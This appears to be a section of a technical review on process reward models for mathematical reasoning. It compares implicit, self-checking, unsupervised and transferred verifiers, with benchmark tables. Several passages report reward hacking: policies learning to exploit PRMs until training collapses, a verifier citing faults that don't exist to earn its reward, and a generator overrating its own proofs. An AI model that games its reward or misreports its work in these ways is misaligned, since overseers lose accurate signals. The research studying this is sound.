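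### Alignment with the policy and independence from its mistakes

A prover is useful for learning when it broadly agrees with the policy about which steps lead to success. A prover chosen for this agreement may be a poor choice for a PRM that is supposed to catch errors, because that PRM is most useful when it rejects mistakes that the policy would accept.

An advantage also doesn't measure whether a step is valid. One solution in the Math-Shepherd section treats 481 as prime. A strong prover that notices and repairs this mistake succeeds about as often after the step as before it, so the advantage is close to zero. If a prover sometimes avoids the mistake but never repairs it, the advantage is clearly negative. The less capable prover supplies the better error label here, because the mistake leads it to an answer that doesn't match the known one. If a prover always makes the same mistake,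 it fails both before and after the step, and the advantage is zero. Like other rollout labels, advantages don't reliably penalise mistakes that leave the answer unchanged, and they can penalise valid steps.

The known answer is available during labelling but not when the PAV scores solutions to new problems. For those, the PAV has to rely on what it learned from the labels and from its backbone, and in these experiments neither source was far removed from the policy.

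| Experiment | Policy | Prover | PAV's backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main search results | Gemma 2B, 9B or 27B | Best-of-4 version of the policy | Gemma 9B |
| Search with provers of different sizes | Gemma 2B, 9B or 27B | Versions of Gemma 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 9B |
| Reinforcement learning | Gemma 2B or 9B | Gemma 2B or 9B before reinforcement learning | Gemma 9B |

All the models are Gemma models, and in the main search results the prover ranks steps exactly as the policy's own rollouts would. The 9B policy has the same backbone as the PAV but gained about as much as the 2B policy, so sharing a backbone wasn't an obvious handicap. This is weak evidence, because the two policies differ in ability and a blind spot common to all Gemma models would affect both.

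Setlur and colleagues judged their PAVs by final-answer accuracy, which follows from their view that process rewards shouldn't mainly measure whether steps are correct. They didn't measure how often a PAV gives a wrong step a positive advantage, or whether this happens more often with Gemma's mistakes than with another model's. Finding out would take two separate changes. Using a prover from another family, with the PAV still built on Gemma, would show how much the labels contribute to shared errors. Training a PAV from another family on the same labels would show how much the backbone contributes.

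## Reward models taken from the policy itself

Setlur and colleagues took their labels from a second model. Other methods build the reward model from the policy itself, using its starting weights, its judgements of its own answers, or its internal activity as it writes. If a common origin leads to common errors, these reward models should share the most errors with the policy. Some are trained on answer keys or human grades, which contain information the policy lacks, while others use no outside labels.

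### Step scores without step labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from a model that learns only whether final answers are right. They start with two copies of one language model. The reference copy, π_ref, stays fixed, and training changes the other copy, π_θ. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β·log( π_θ(y) / π_ref(y) )

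where π(y) is the probability that a model writes y, and β is a constant, here 0.05. A solution scores above zero if training has made it more likely. In the simplest version, training pushes σ(r) towards 1 for solutions with right answers and towards 0 for the rest.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). The log ratio is therefore a sum over tokens, and adding up only the tokens in one step gives that step's score:

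β·log( π_θ(step | earlier text) / π_ref(step | earlier text) )

Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM. In the algebra example from the first section, suppose the reference model expands the bracket correctly 60% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. The correct step then scores 0.05·log(0.9/0.6) = 0.020, and the wrong one scores 0.05·log(0.1/0.4) = −0.069.

Let q_t be the sum of the scores up to step t. Yuan and colleagues prove that

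q_t = β·log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

where the average runs over the ways π_ref might finish the solution. The proof is short. Since exp(r/β) is just π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), averaging it over π_ref's continuations adds up the probabilities that π_θ gives to every possible ending. These sum to 1, which leaves the ratio for the text so far.

They conclude that q_t is the expected outcome reward at step t. But the formula averages the model's own scores, not the true outcomes, and it holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It also implies that exp(r/β) averages 1 over the reference model's solutions to any problem. With β = 0.05, at most half of those solutions can score above 0.035, however easy the problem is. The scores can rank solutions to the same problem, but they aren't probabilities of success.

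Yuan and colleagues trained the PRM on solutions sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also its backbone, using eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 for three policies. The last row uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of solutions to score the right one above the wrong one.

| What chose the solution | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
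|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B's own probabilities | 18.4% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| PRM with Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% |
| Implicit PRM, single solutions | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% |
| Implicit PRM, pairs (DPO) | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |

The Math-Shepherd version needed about 39 times as much computation as the implicit PRM trained on single solutions. However, the single-solution PRM beat a plain majority vote only when Yuan and colleagues combined it with majority voting.

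Answer keys are the only outside information here. The 8-billion-parameter Llama policy wrote the training solutions and has the same backbone as the PRM, yet the DPO version of the PRM raised that policy's accuracy by 12 points. Comparing the three policies' gains can't reveal shared errors because the policies differ too much in ability, and Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how often the PRM accepts each policy's wrong solutions.

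DPO training also reduced the share of MATH-500 problems the reward model could solve by itself, from 45.2% to 25.8%. The mistakes a model makes when solving problems may therefore be a poor guide to the mistakes it accepts when judging solutions.

### PRIME: updating the reward model as the policy learns

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, brought the implicit PRM into reinforcement learning with a method called PRIME. The model card for *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* on Hugging Face describes the loop:

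1. The policy and the PRM start as copies of the same fine-tuned model.
2. The policy writes new solutions, a program checks the answers, and the PRM scores the solutions.
3. The PRM trains on these solutions, using the program's verdicts as labels.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the step scores and the verdicts.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that PRIME judges a solution by comparing its rewards with those of the other solutions to the same problem.

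The PRM usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so every step scores zero at first because the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Everything the PRM then learns about correctness comes from the answer keys. Because it trains on fresh solutions, it can learn to catch new mistakes as the policy starts making them, provided they change the final answer.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 15.1% across several reasoning benchmarks. The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the step scores, because PRIME also rewards correct answers. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared PRIME with reinforcement learning on final answers alone. PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher on two Qwen models and 0.3 and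 0.6 points lower on two Llama models.

### Which step gets the credit

Gao and colleagues think the step scores are unreliable. Training an implicit PRM constrains only the total score of a solution, but the PRM's users rely on the step scores. Suppose a wrong solution has three steps and a total of −3. The steps could score 0, 0 and −3, or −3, 0 and 0, and the training penalty would be the same. The PRM may therefore give a low score to the wrong step, or to a formatting quirk that is common in failed solutions. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data but often generalise poorly.

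Unlimited data would remove the ambiguity, because the probabilities of all complete solutions determine the probability of every step. In practice, a PRM is trained on only a few solutions per problem, and these soon diverge, so the training data rarely include two continuations of the same step to compare.

Gao and colleagues' repair is to train the score at every point in the solution, not only at the end. After t tokens the score is

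v_t = (β/t)·Σ log( π_θ(token i) / π_ref(token i) ), for i from 1 to t

Training pushes v_t above a margin throughout a successful solution and below minus that margin throughout a failed one. Each solution thus serves as one rollout from each of its steps, as in Math-Shepherd with N = 1, but without extra sampling. A single label is very noisy, but over many solutions the scores should reflect how often the policy succeeds from a given point.

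The table gives scores on ProcessBench, the test of locating the first error, and average best-of-N accuracy on two sets of problems.

| Backbone | ProcessBench F1: implicit PRM | ProcessBench F1: repaired | Best-of-N: implicit PRM | Best-of-N: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
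| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

The repair helped much more with locating errors than with choosing answers. Adding the repaired scores to final-answer rewards in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The best F1 here, 45.6, is far below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on filtered step labels.

The best-of-N test used solutions from the policy that wrote the training data, while ProcessBench used solutions from other models. The original implicit PRM did nearly as well as the repaired one on best-of-N but clearly worse on ProcessBench, so it seems to have had more trouble with unfamiliar solutions than with its own policy's. But the two tests set different tasks, and ProcessBench's solutions also have a different format, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause of the weaker ProcessBench results. They did not compare error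 rates on matched solutions from different models.

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to PRIME, arguing that its reward formula holds only under strict assumptions about the reward function and the policy. They instead train the reward model to prefer an expert's solutions to the policy's, which gives it more outside information than an answer key would.

### Reasoning models as their own checkers

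A policy can also check its own answers, with no PRM training. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. When prompted to find the first error in ProcessBench's solutions, they scored 83.7 and 83.5, compared with 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Some of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the reasoning models generate reasoning before they judge a solution and the PRM doesn't. Feng, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems, and it got better at locating errors as its accuracy improved.

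The same link between solving and judging is a drawback for self-checking. Feng, Chen and colleagues recorded whether each model could solve the ProcessBench problems, and their counts give the following shares of correct judgements.

| Model | Problems it solved | Problems it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78% | 61% |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |

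A model's own wrong answers come from problems it fails to solve, and it judges solutions to those problems least accurately. But the solutions in this test came from other models, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model is especially lenient towards its own solutions. Some problems may be hard both to solve and to judge.

Feng, Chen and colleagues also gave each model its own solution as a reference when it judged another solution. The F1 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 59.8 to 83.2 on GSM8K, but only from 35.7 to 37.4 on the much harder Omni-MATH, where its own solution is more often wrong. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse overall.

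In the next test, each model chose among its own answers to problems from three mathematics competitions. With 64 solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B exactly matched majority voting for both models.

| Who chose among 64 solutions | QwQ-32B: AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 / CNMO 2024 | DeepSeek-R1: AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 / CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.7% / 76.7% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 76.7% / 83.3% |
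| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 86.7% / 76.7% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 76.7% / 83.3% |
| The model itself | 90.0% / 80.0% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 83.3% / 83.3% |

The gains from self-scoring are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each model got two more right with self-scoring than with majority voting. The Qwen PRM was as unhelpful to QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, as it was to DeepSeek-R1, which is not.

### Self-scoring on hard problems

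Shared errors should show most clearly on problems that a model nearly always gets wrong. On one CNMO problem, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, but only 2 of those 55 were right. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39 solutions to the same problem, and 10 of those were right. Feng, Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models judge themselves more reliably.

Their counts for all the hard problems suggest otherwise. The table adds them up, using the rates defined in the first section.

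| | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 12 | 14 |
| Solutions that were right | 18 of 768 (2%) | 107 of 896 (12%) |
| Right solutions accepted (TPR) | 6 of 18 (33%) | 37 of 107 (35%) |
| Wrong solutions accepted (FPR) | 168 of 750 (22%) | 165 of 789 (21%) |
| Accepted solutions that were right (precision) | 3% | 18% |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both did a poor job of telling right solutions from wrong ones on these problems. Each accepted about a third of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, though QwQ-32B's true positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on 18 solutions. DeepSeek-R1's precision was higher mainly because more of its solutions were right.

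The false positives also cluster by problem. QwQ-32B accepted 87% of its wrong solutions to that CNMO problem, but only 3% on two of the AIME problems. This is consistent with the model repeating one mistake on a given problem and either usually catching it or usually missing it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 64% of its wrong solutions to the CNMO problem, so something about the problem may lead both models to accept wrong solutions.

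QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 score their own solutions without an answer key or human grades, although both were trained using answer keys. Feng, Chen and colleagues had each model judge only its own solutions to these problems. Having the models also judge each other's solutions would show whether they are more lenient towards their own or these problems are just hard for them.

### Labels from the model's own probabilities

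Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM without step labels or answer keys. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and read off the probability that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives to each mark. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p⁻(j) + Σ log p⁺(t), for t from 1 to j − 1

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the two marks. If no step is wrong, the score is the sum of log p⁺ over all the steps. The PRM, which is the same Qwen model with a small set of extra weights, learns to predict the error positions that score highest.

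This can't by itself supply information the model lacks. Suppose the last step of a solution is wrong, but the model gives "−" only a 30% probability there. "No error" then scores higher than the error's true position, and the PRM learns to accept the mistake.

To get better judgements, Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. At first this also rewarded useless patterns, such as marking the first step wrong in every solution, so they added a penalty for such patterns.

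The unsupervised PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with about 37 when the same model scored each solution separately. However, Feng, Chen and colleagues got 52.2 from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct just by prompting it to judge the solutions. So the PRM doesn't seem to judge solutions any better than the model does with a good prompt, though it takes less compute to run than a model that writes out a critique.

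The unsupervised PRM scored 60.1% on average when choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. An otherwise identical PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 60.0%, and the best of eight other PRMs scored 60.8%. This test barely separates good PRMs from bad ones, so it is weak evidence about the value of the human labels.

As a training reward, the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit than the supervised one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed its training with the unsupervised PRM as the only reward and reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from answer keys. With the supervised PRM, its training collapsed within 50 rounds. Another policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to exploit both PRMs, after about 100 rounds with the unsupervised one and 30 with the supervised one. Both PRMs share a backbone, so the difference must come from how they were trained, but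 Gadetsky and colleagues have not identified the exact cause.

The method uses no outside judgments of correctness, but its training solutions come from PRM800K, and OpenAI had used answer keys to choose most of them. Gadetsky and colleagues did not compare the PRM's errors on Qwen solutions with its errors on other solutions. In a tree search with a budget of 256 solutions, the PRM beat majority voting by 6.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Errors shared by the PRM and the Qwen policy could explain the smaller gain for Qwen, but that policy was also more accurate and had less room to improve.

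### Reading the generator's hidden states

A model may hold information about its mistakes that doesn't appear in its text. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) look for this information in the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes as it writes. A small verifier, with about 2 million parameters, reads the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step and ranks the candidate solutions. It learns from the generator's own solutions and whether their final answers were right, while the generator stays unchanged.

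Li and Zhu compared it with a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads only the text. The smaller verifier did as well or better in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and test set.

This is the closest architectural link between verifier and policy in this section, since the verifier's only input is the policy's representation of the solution. If a wrong step and a right one have the same representation, the verifier can't tell them apart. But the policy may write a wrong step while its hidden states carry signs of uncertainty, and training with answer keys can teach the verifier to recognise those signs. In that case, the shared backbone would help the verifier catch the policy's errors. Li and Zhu report how well the verifier ranks solutions, but not whether it misses more of its own generator's mistakes than of another model's.

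### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier and a prover that train each other

Mathematical proofs often have no final answer to compare with a key, so the outside information must come from another source. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had human experts grade proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and grade it. The verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' grade and s′ is the verifier's. Unlike a PRM, the verifier gives one grade to the whole proof, though its critique discusses individual steps.

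The verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade and justifying it with faults that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults are real and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, so the rise may partly reflect the verifier learning to score well with the meta-verifier.

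The second check applies human judgement only to the criticisms the verifier makes. If the verifier misses a real fault, the meta-verifier has nothing to examine. Only the experts' grades of the proofs can correct that kind of error, which is the most important kind if the verifier and the proof generator share blind spots.

The generator starts from the verifier's weights and trains on the verifier's grades. As it improves, its proofs contain subtler errors. These proofs become training data for the next verifier, which starts from a model that can both write and grade proofs.

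Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to label it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The two models share a backbone, so a gap in it can't explain why only the generator missed the flaws. Training for high grades may have made the generator overconfident, or it may be harder to judge a proof in the same response that produced it. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or compare it with how the generator judges other models' proofs.

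To make the generator more honest, Shao and colleagues based 76% of its reward on the proof's grade and 24% on its self-assessment. A worthless proof receives a reward of 0 if the self-assessment rates it as perfect, and 0.24 if the self-assessment rates it as worthless and describes its faults accurately.

Humans graded proofs only in the earlier rounds. In the last two, the system labelled new proofs as follows:

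1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a fault, several times over, and a majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no critique reports a valid fault, the proof gets a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs.

Quality checks found that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Repeating the critique works for faults that the verifier sometimes detects. If each critique has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if the chance is 0.1%, they will all miss it 94% of the time. When they all miss it, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the fault.

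In the final tests, the generator checked its own proofs, refining a pool of them until one passed all 64 checks or it reached the limit of 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually found the real faults in its proofs. With a strict enough threshold, then, a model can check itself well, at least on the 24 competition problems tested.

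On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored higher than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Shao and colleagues' final verifier graded all three. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator had trained on grades from the same line of verifiers, so it may have learned to make errors they miss. Expert grades for a sample of proofs from all three models would show how much of its lead came from better proofs.

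## Scoring the work of an unfamiliar policy

Developers often download a PRM and use it to score a policy whose rollouts were not in its training data. A PRM with no connection to the policy may share fewer of the policy's errors, but it can also score solutions incorrectly because they differ from those it was trained on.

### Long, self-correcting solutions

Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models to think at length before they answer. Their output includes tentative approaches, doubts, checks on small cases and restarts, whereas most PRMs were trained on ordinary worked solutions. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on three reasoning models and four ordinary mathematics models. At each step the policy wrote five continuations, and the one the PRM scored highest became the next step. The table shows accuracy without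 and with this guidance.

| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
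| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |

Guidance raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons for the ordinary models and lowered it in eight of nine for the reasoning models. Some of the losses could be due to chance, since 1.2 points on MATH-500 is only six problems. There is stronger evidence that the gains mostly disappeared. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had also not beaten majority voting when Feng, Chen and colleagues used it on QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

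The one exception is the biggest gain in the table, from 24% to 41.5%, which Dontsov and colleagues don't explain. The same model's 54% on MATH-500 is also puzzling, because *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists 92.4% for a slightly smaller model that also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If the test cut off some long traces before they reached an answer, part of the failure would not be due to the PRM's judgement.

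Guidance failed for both Qwen3-8B, which is related to the PRM, and GPT-OSS-20B, which isn't, so model family doesn't explain the pattern. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it either. DeepSeekMath-7B was also trained with reinforcement learning, though it didn't learn to think at length, and it gained from guidance on all three benchmarks.

The ordinary models show a faint sign of shared errors. All four had about the same room to improve on MinervaMath, where four attempts instead of one raised the share of problems solved at least once by 9 to 11 points. Guidance added between 4.7 and 8.5 points for the three unrelated models, but only 1.1 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more than NuminaMath-7B on OlympiadBench. It is also the strongest of the four, so its mistakes may be harder for any PRM to spot.

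### What the PRM responds to

To look for a cause, Dontsov and colleagues took 12,000 steps from each policy and recorded the activity in every layer of the PRM. They used linear regression to predict the PRM's scores from each layer's activity. The early layers predicted almost nothing for ordinary models, but for reasoning models the second layer accounted for more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly represent simple properties of the text, so the scores for reasoning models seem to depend on these properties.

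They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. People can then look up which text activates each feature. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 60 active at a time. In a middle layer, 50 features were reliably more active on reasoning models' text than on the other models' text. Of these, 40 responded to formatting such as line breaks, punctuation and special characters. The other ten responded to mathematical content, including the terms "slope" and "remainder".

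The 80% applies only to those 50 features. Dontsov and colleagues selected them for distinguishing two kinds of text that differ in formatting, so it isn't surprising that most of them detect formatting. The team also didn't test whether switching the features off changed the scores. The PRM clearly detects the unfamiliar style, but we don't know whether the style causes the bad scores.

Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence that a PRM favours the style of solution it was trained on. They compared two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, both built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on rollouts from a Mistral model, which averaged 237 tokens per solution, and the other on rollouts from a DeepSeek model, which averaged 333. With the same search budget, the same policy generated nearly twice as many tokens when guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM as when guided by the Mistral-trained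 one. In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short solutions with wrong answers.

### Errors that add up over many steps

Length alone is a problem because a longer solution gives a PRM more steps to misjudge. If a PRM rejects 2% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it accepts 82% of sound 10-step solutions but only 13% of sound 100-step solutions.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) compared PRMs and ORMs on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions from 14 domains, including law and health. It tested an ordinary version of each and a generative version that writes a critique before scoring. All four models had the same backbone and were trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

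In mathematics, where the PRMs learned from PRM800K's human labels, the ordinary PRM beat the ordinary ORM, as in earlier work. Across the 14 domains, the ordinary PRM and ORM did about equally well, the generative ORM did best, and the generative PRM did much worse than the others. The pattern also held for four policies whose solutions were not in the training data: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

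Lee and colleagues argue that step errors compound. They measure a verifier's error as the log of its score minus the log of the true score, and prove that for a PRM the average squared error is at least

(σ² − 2γ)·T

where T is the number of steps. A bound of this form arises when each step contributes an error with variance σ² and errors at different steps can cancel only to a limited extent, which γ measures. The corresponding bound for an ORM doesn't contain T, but only because the theorem assumes that the ORM's variance stays below a fixed limit at any length. The theorems therefore show how a PRM can fail on long solutions without showing that an ORM won't. Adding up log errors also fits a product of step scores better than the minimum, which the experiments used.

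In the experiments, both PRMs lost accuracy faster than the ORMs as solutions got longer. Across domains, the correlation between average solution length and gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative PRM but only −0.06 for the ordinary PRM. Long solutions were also partly unfamiliar to the generative PRM, because its training critiques had to agree with the step labels up to the first error. This requirement removed many long solutions and left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM.

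Self-correction causes a different problem, because PRM training usually treats everything after the first error as wrong. Lee and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRMs did particularly badly, and those with 7 billion parameters did worse than those with 1.5 billion. But Lee and colleagues counted accepting these solutions as correct, whereas the Qwen team had credited its PRMs for rejecting the wrong step in the same kind of solution. A PRM should accept such a solution if the policy corrected its error, but not if it reached the right answer by luck. ProcessBench marks the first error but not whether the policy later corrected it, so we can't tell from this test how many of the rejections were mistakes.

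### Guided search on a familiar policy

A PRM can also fail on a familiar policy. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and DeepSeekMath-7B as policies, started each PRM as a copy of its policy, and used Math-Shepherd's public data to train both. It then compared PRM-guided beam search with plain repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

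On GSM8K, guided search scored more than 20 points higher than repeated sampling with one solution per problem. By 16 solutions, repeated sampling had overtaken it, and at 32 guided search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, it was nearly 30 points behind at 32 solutions. That gap grew with difficulty, from 12 points on the easiest level to 38 on the hardest for DeepSeekMath-7B.

Search does worse here because it permanently discards partial solutions that score low. Yu and colleagues traced failed searches guided by another verifier, which predicts the final outcome from a partial solution. In 77% to 89% of failures, the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. In the rest, the policy hadn't written one. Picking partial solutions at random, with a preference for high scores, made selection up to 11.8 points more accurate than always keeping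 the top-scoring ones.

Coverage favors repeated sampling, since a user without an answer key would still have to find the right solution among the 32. Guided search also tends to produce solutions with the same early steps, which reduces variety even when the PRM's scores are accurate. Still, the result shows that a PRM can do very badly even when the policy hasn't changed. The paper's "out-of-distribution" tests changed the problems, not the policy, by leaving one difficulty level out of training. At level 4, this increased the PRM's deficit only from 44 to 46 points.

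### Matching the search method to the policy and PRM

Liu and colleagues tested seven PRMs on Llama and Qwen policies with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search, which splits a beam search into separate branches to keep the solutions varied.

Best-of-N usually worked best with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, while step-by-step search did better with PRMs from Skywork and Qwen, both built on Qwen2.5-Math models. Liu and colleagues explain that a PRM that generalises poorly to a policy steers the search towards bad solutions when it is used at every step, whereas best-of-N uses it only at the end.

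The best method also depended on the policy's size and the problem's difficulty. For policies below 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the branching search did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search on hard ones. At 72 billion parameters, best-of-N worked best at every difficulty level. With 512 samples per problem, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, just above the 71.4% that a 405-billion-parameter model scored with one answer per problem. On the harder AIME 2024 exam, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%.

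PRMs from the Qwen family had trained on Qwen solutions, yet they helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct considerably when they guided its searches. The RLHFlow PRMs, which have that Llama model as their backbone, guided it to worse results than majority voting. Their failure is less informative about whether a PRM shares its backbone's errors, because they also did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were probably just weaker overall.

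### When transfer works

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, found that transfer can depend on how a PRM learns from its labels. Their method, called PQM, trains a PRM to rank steps instead of classifying each one separately. For a correct step with score Q_t, the penalty is

−log( exp(Q_t) / ( Σ exp(Q_c) + Σ exp(Q_w + ζ) ) )

The first sum runs over that step, the earlier correct steps and a fixed baseline of 0, and the second runs over the wrong steps. The margin ζ gives wrong steps more weight in the denominator. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores the same as the correct one contributes about 55 times as much, so training keeps pushing their scores apart.

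All the PRMs in the table learned from Math-Shepherd's data. It shows best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 for three policies.

| PRM and backbone | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PRM (one solution) | 24.4% | 18.4% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary PRM, DeepSeekMath-7B | 42.0% | 37.0% | 39.8% |
| PQM (ζ = 2), DeepSeekMath-7B | 41.2% | 35.0% | 51.4% |
| PQM (ζ = 4), DeepSeekMath-7B | 44.6% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
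| PQM (ζ = 4), Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 33.2% | 32.4% | 39.4% |
| PQM (ζ = 4), MetaMath-13B | 34.2% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

The ordinary PRM added about 18 points for each of the two smaller policies but only 2.4 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With that policy, it did better when choosing among 8 solutions (43.6%) than among 128, so the larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it overrated. PQM used the same labels and backbone but added 10 to 14 points, so the origin of the labels and backbone did not make the ordinary PRM's small gain on the larger policy inevitable.

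Transfer can also work when the scores serve as a training reward. *HumblePRM* (2026) used reward models built on Qwen3.5-0.8B to train Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from another family, to handle ambiguous images. Accuracy on these images rose from 59.0% to 63.6% with the PRM and fell to 55.4% with an ORM. On clear images, both raised accuracy by about 3 points.

### Familiar style and inherited blind spots

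Training a PRM on a policy's rollouts teaches it what that policy's solutions look like, including their usual length, layout and mistakes. But if the labels also come from that policy's continuations, the PRM may learn to accept mistakes that the policy sometimes repairs or that don't change its final answer.

Yuan and colleagues provide a rough measure of the net effect. They tested best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 using the two RLHFlow PRMs, which share a backbone but were trained on different models' rollouts.

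| Policy | PRM trained on Mistral rollouts | PRM trained on DeepSeek rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.2% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 71.2% | 73.0% |

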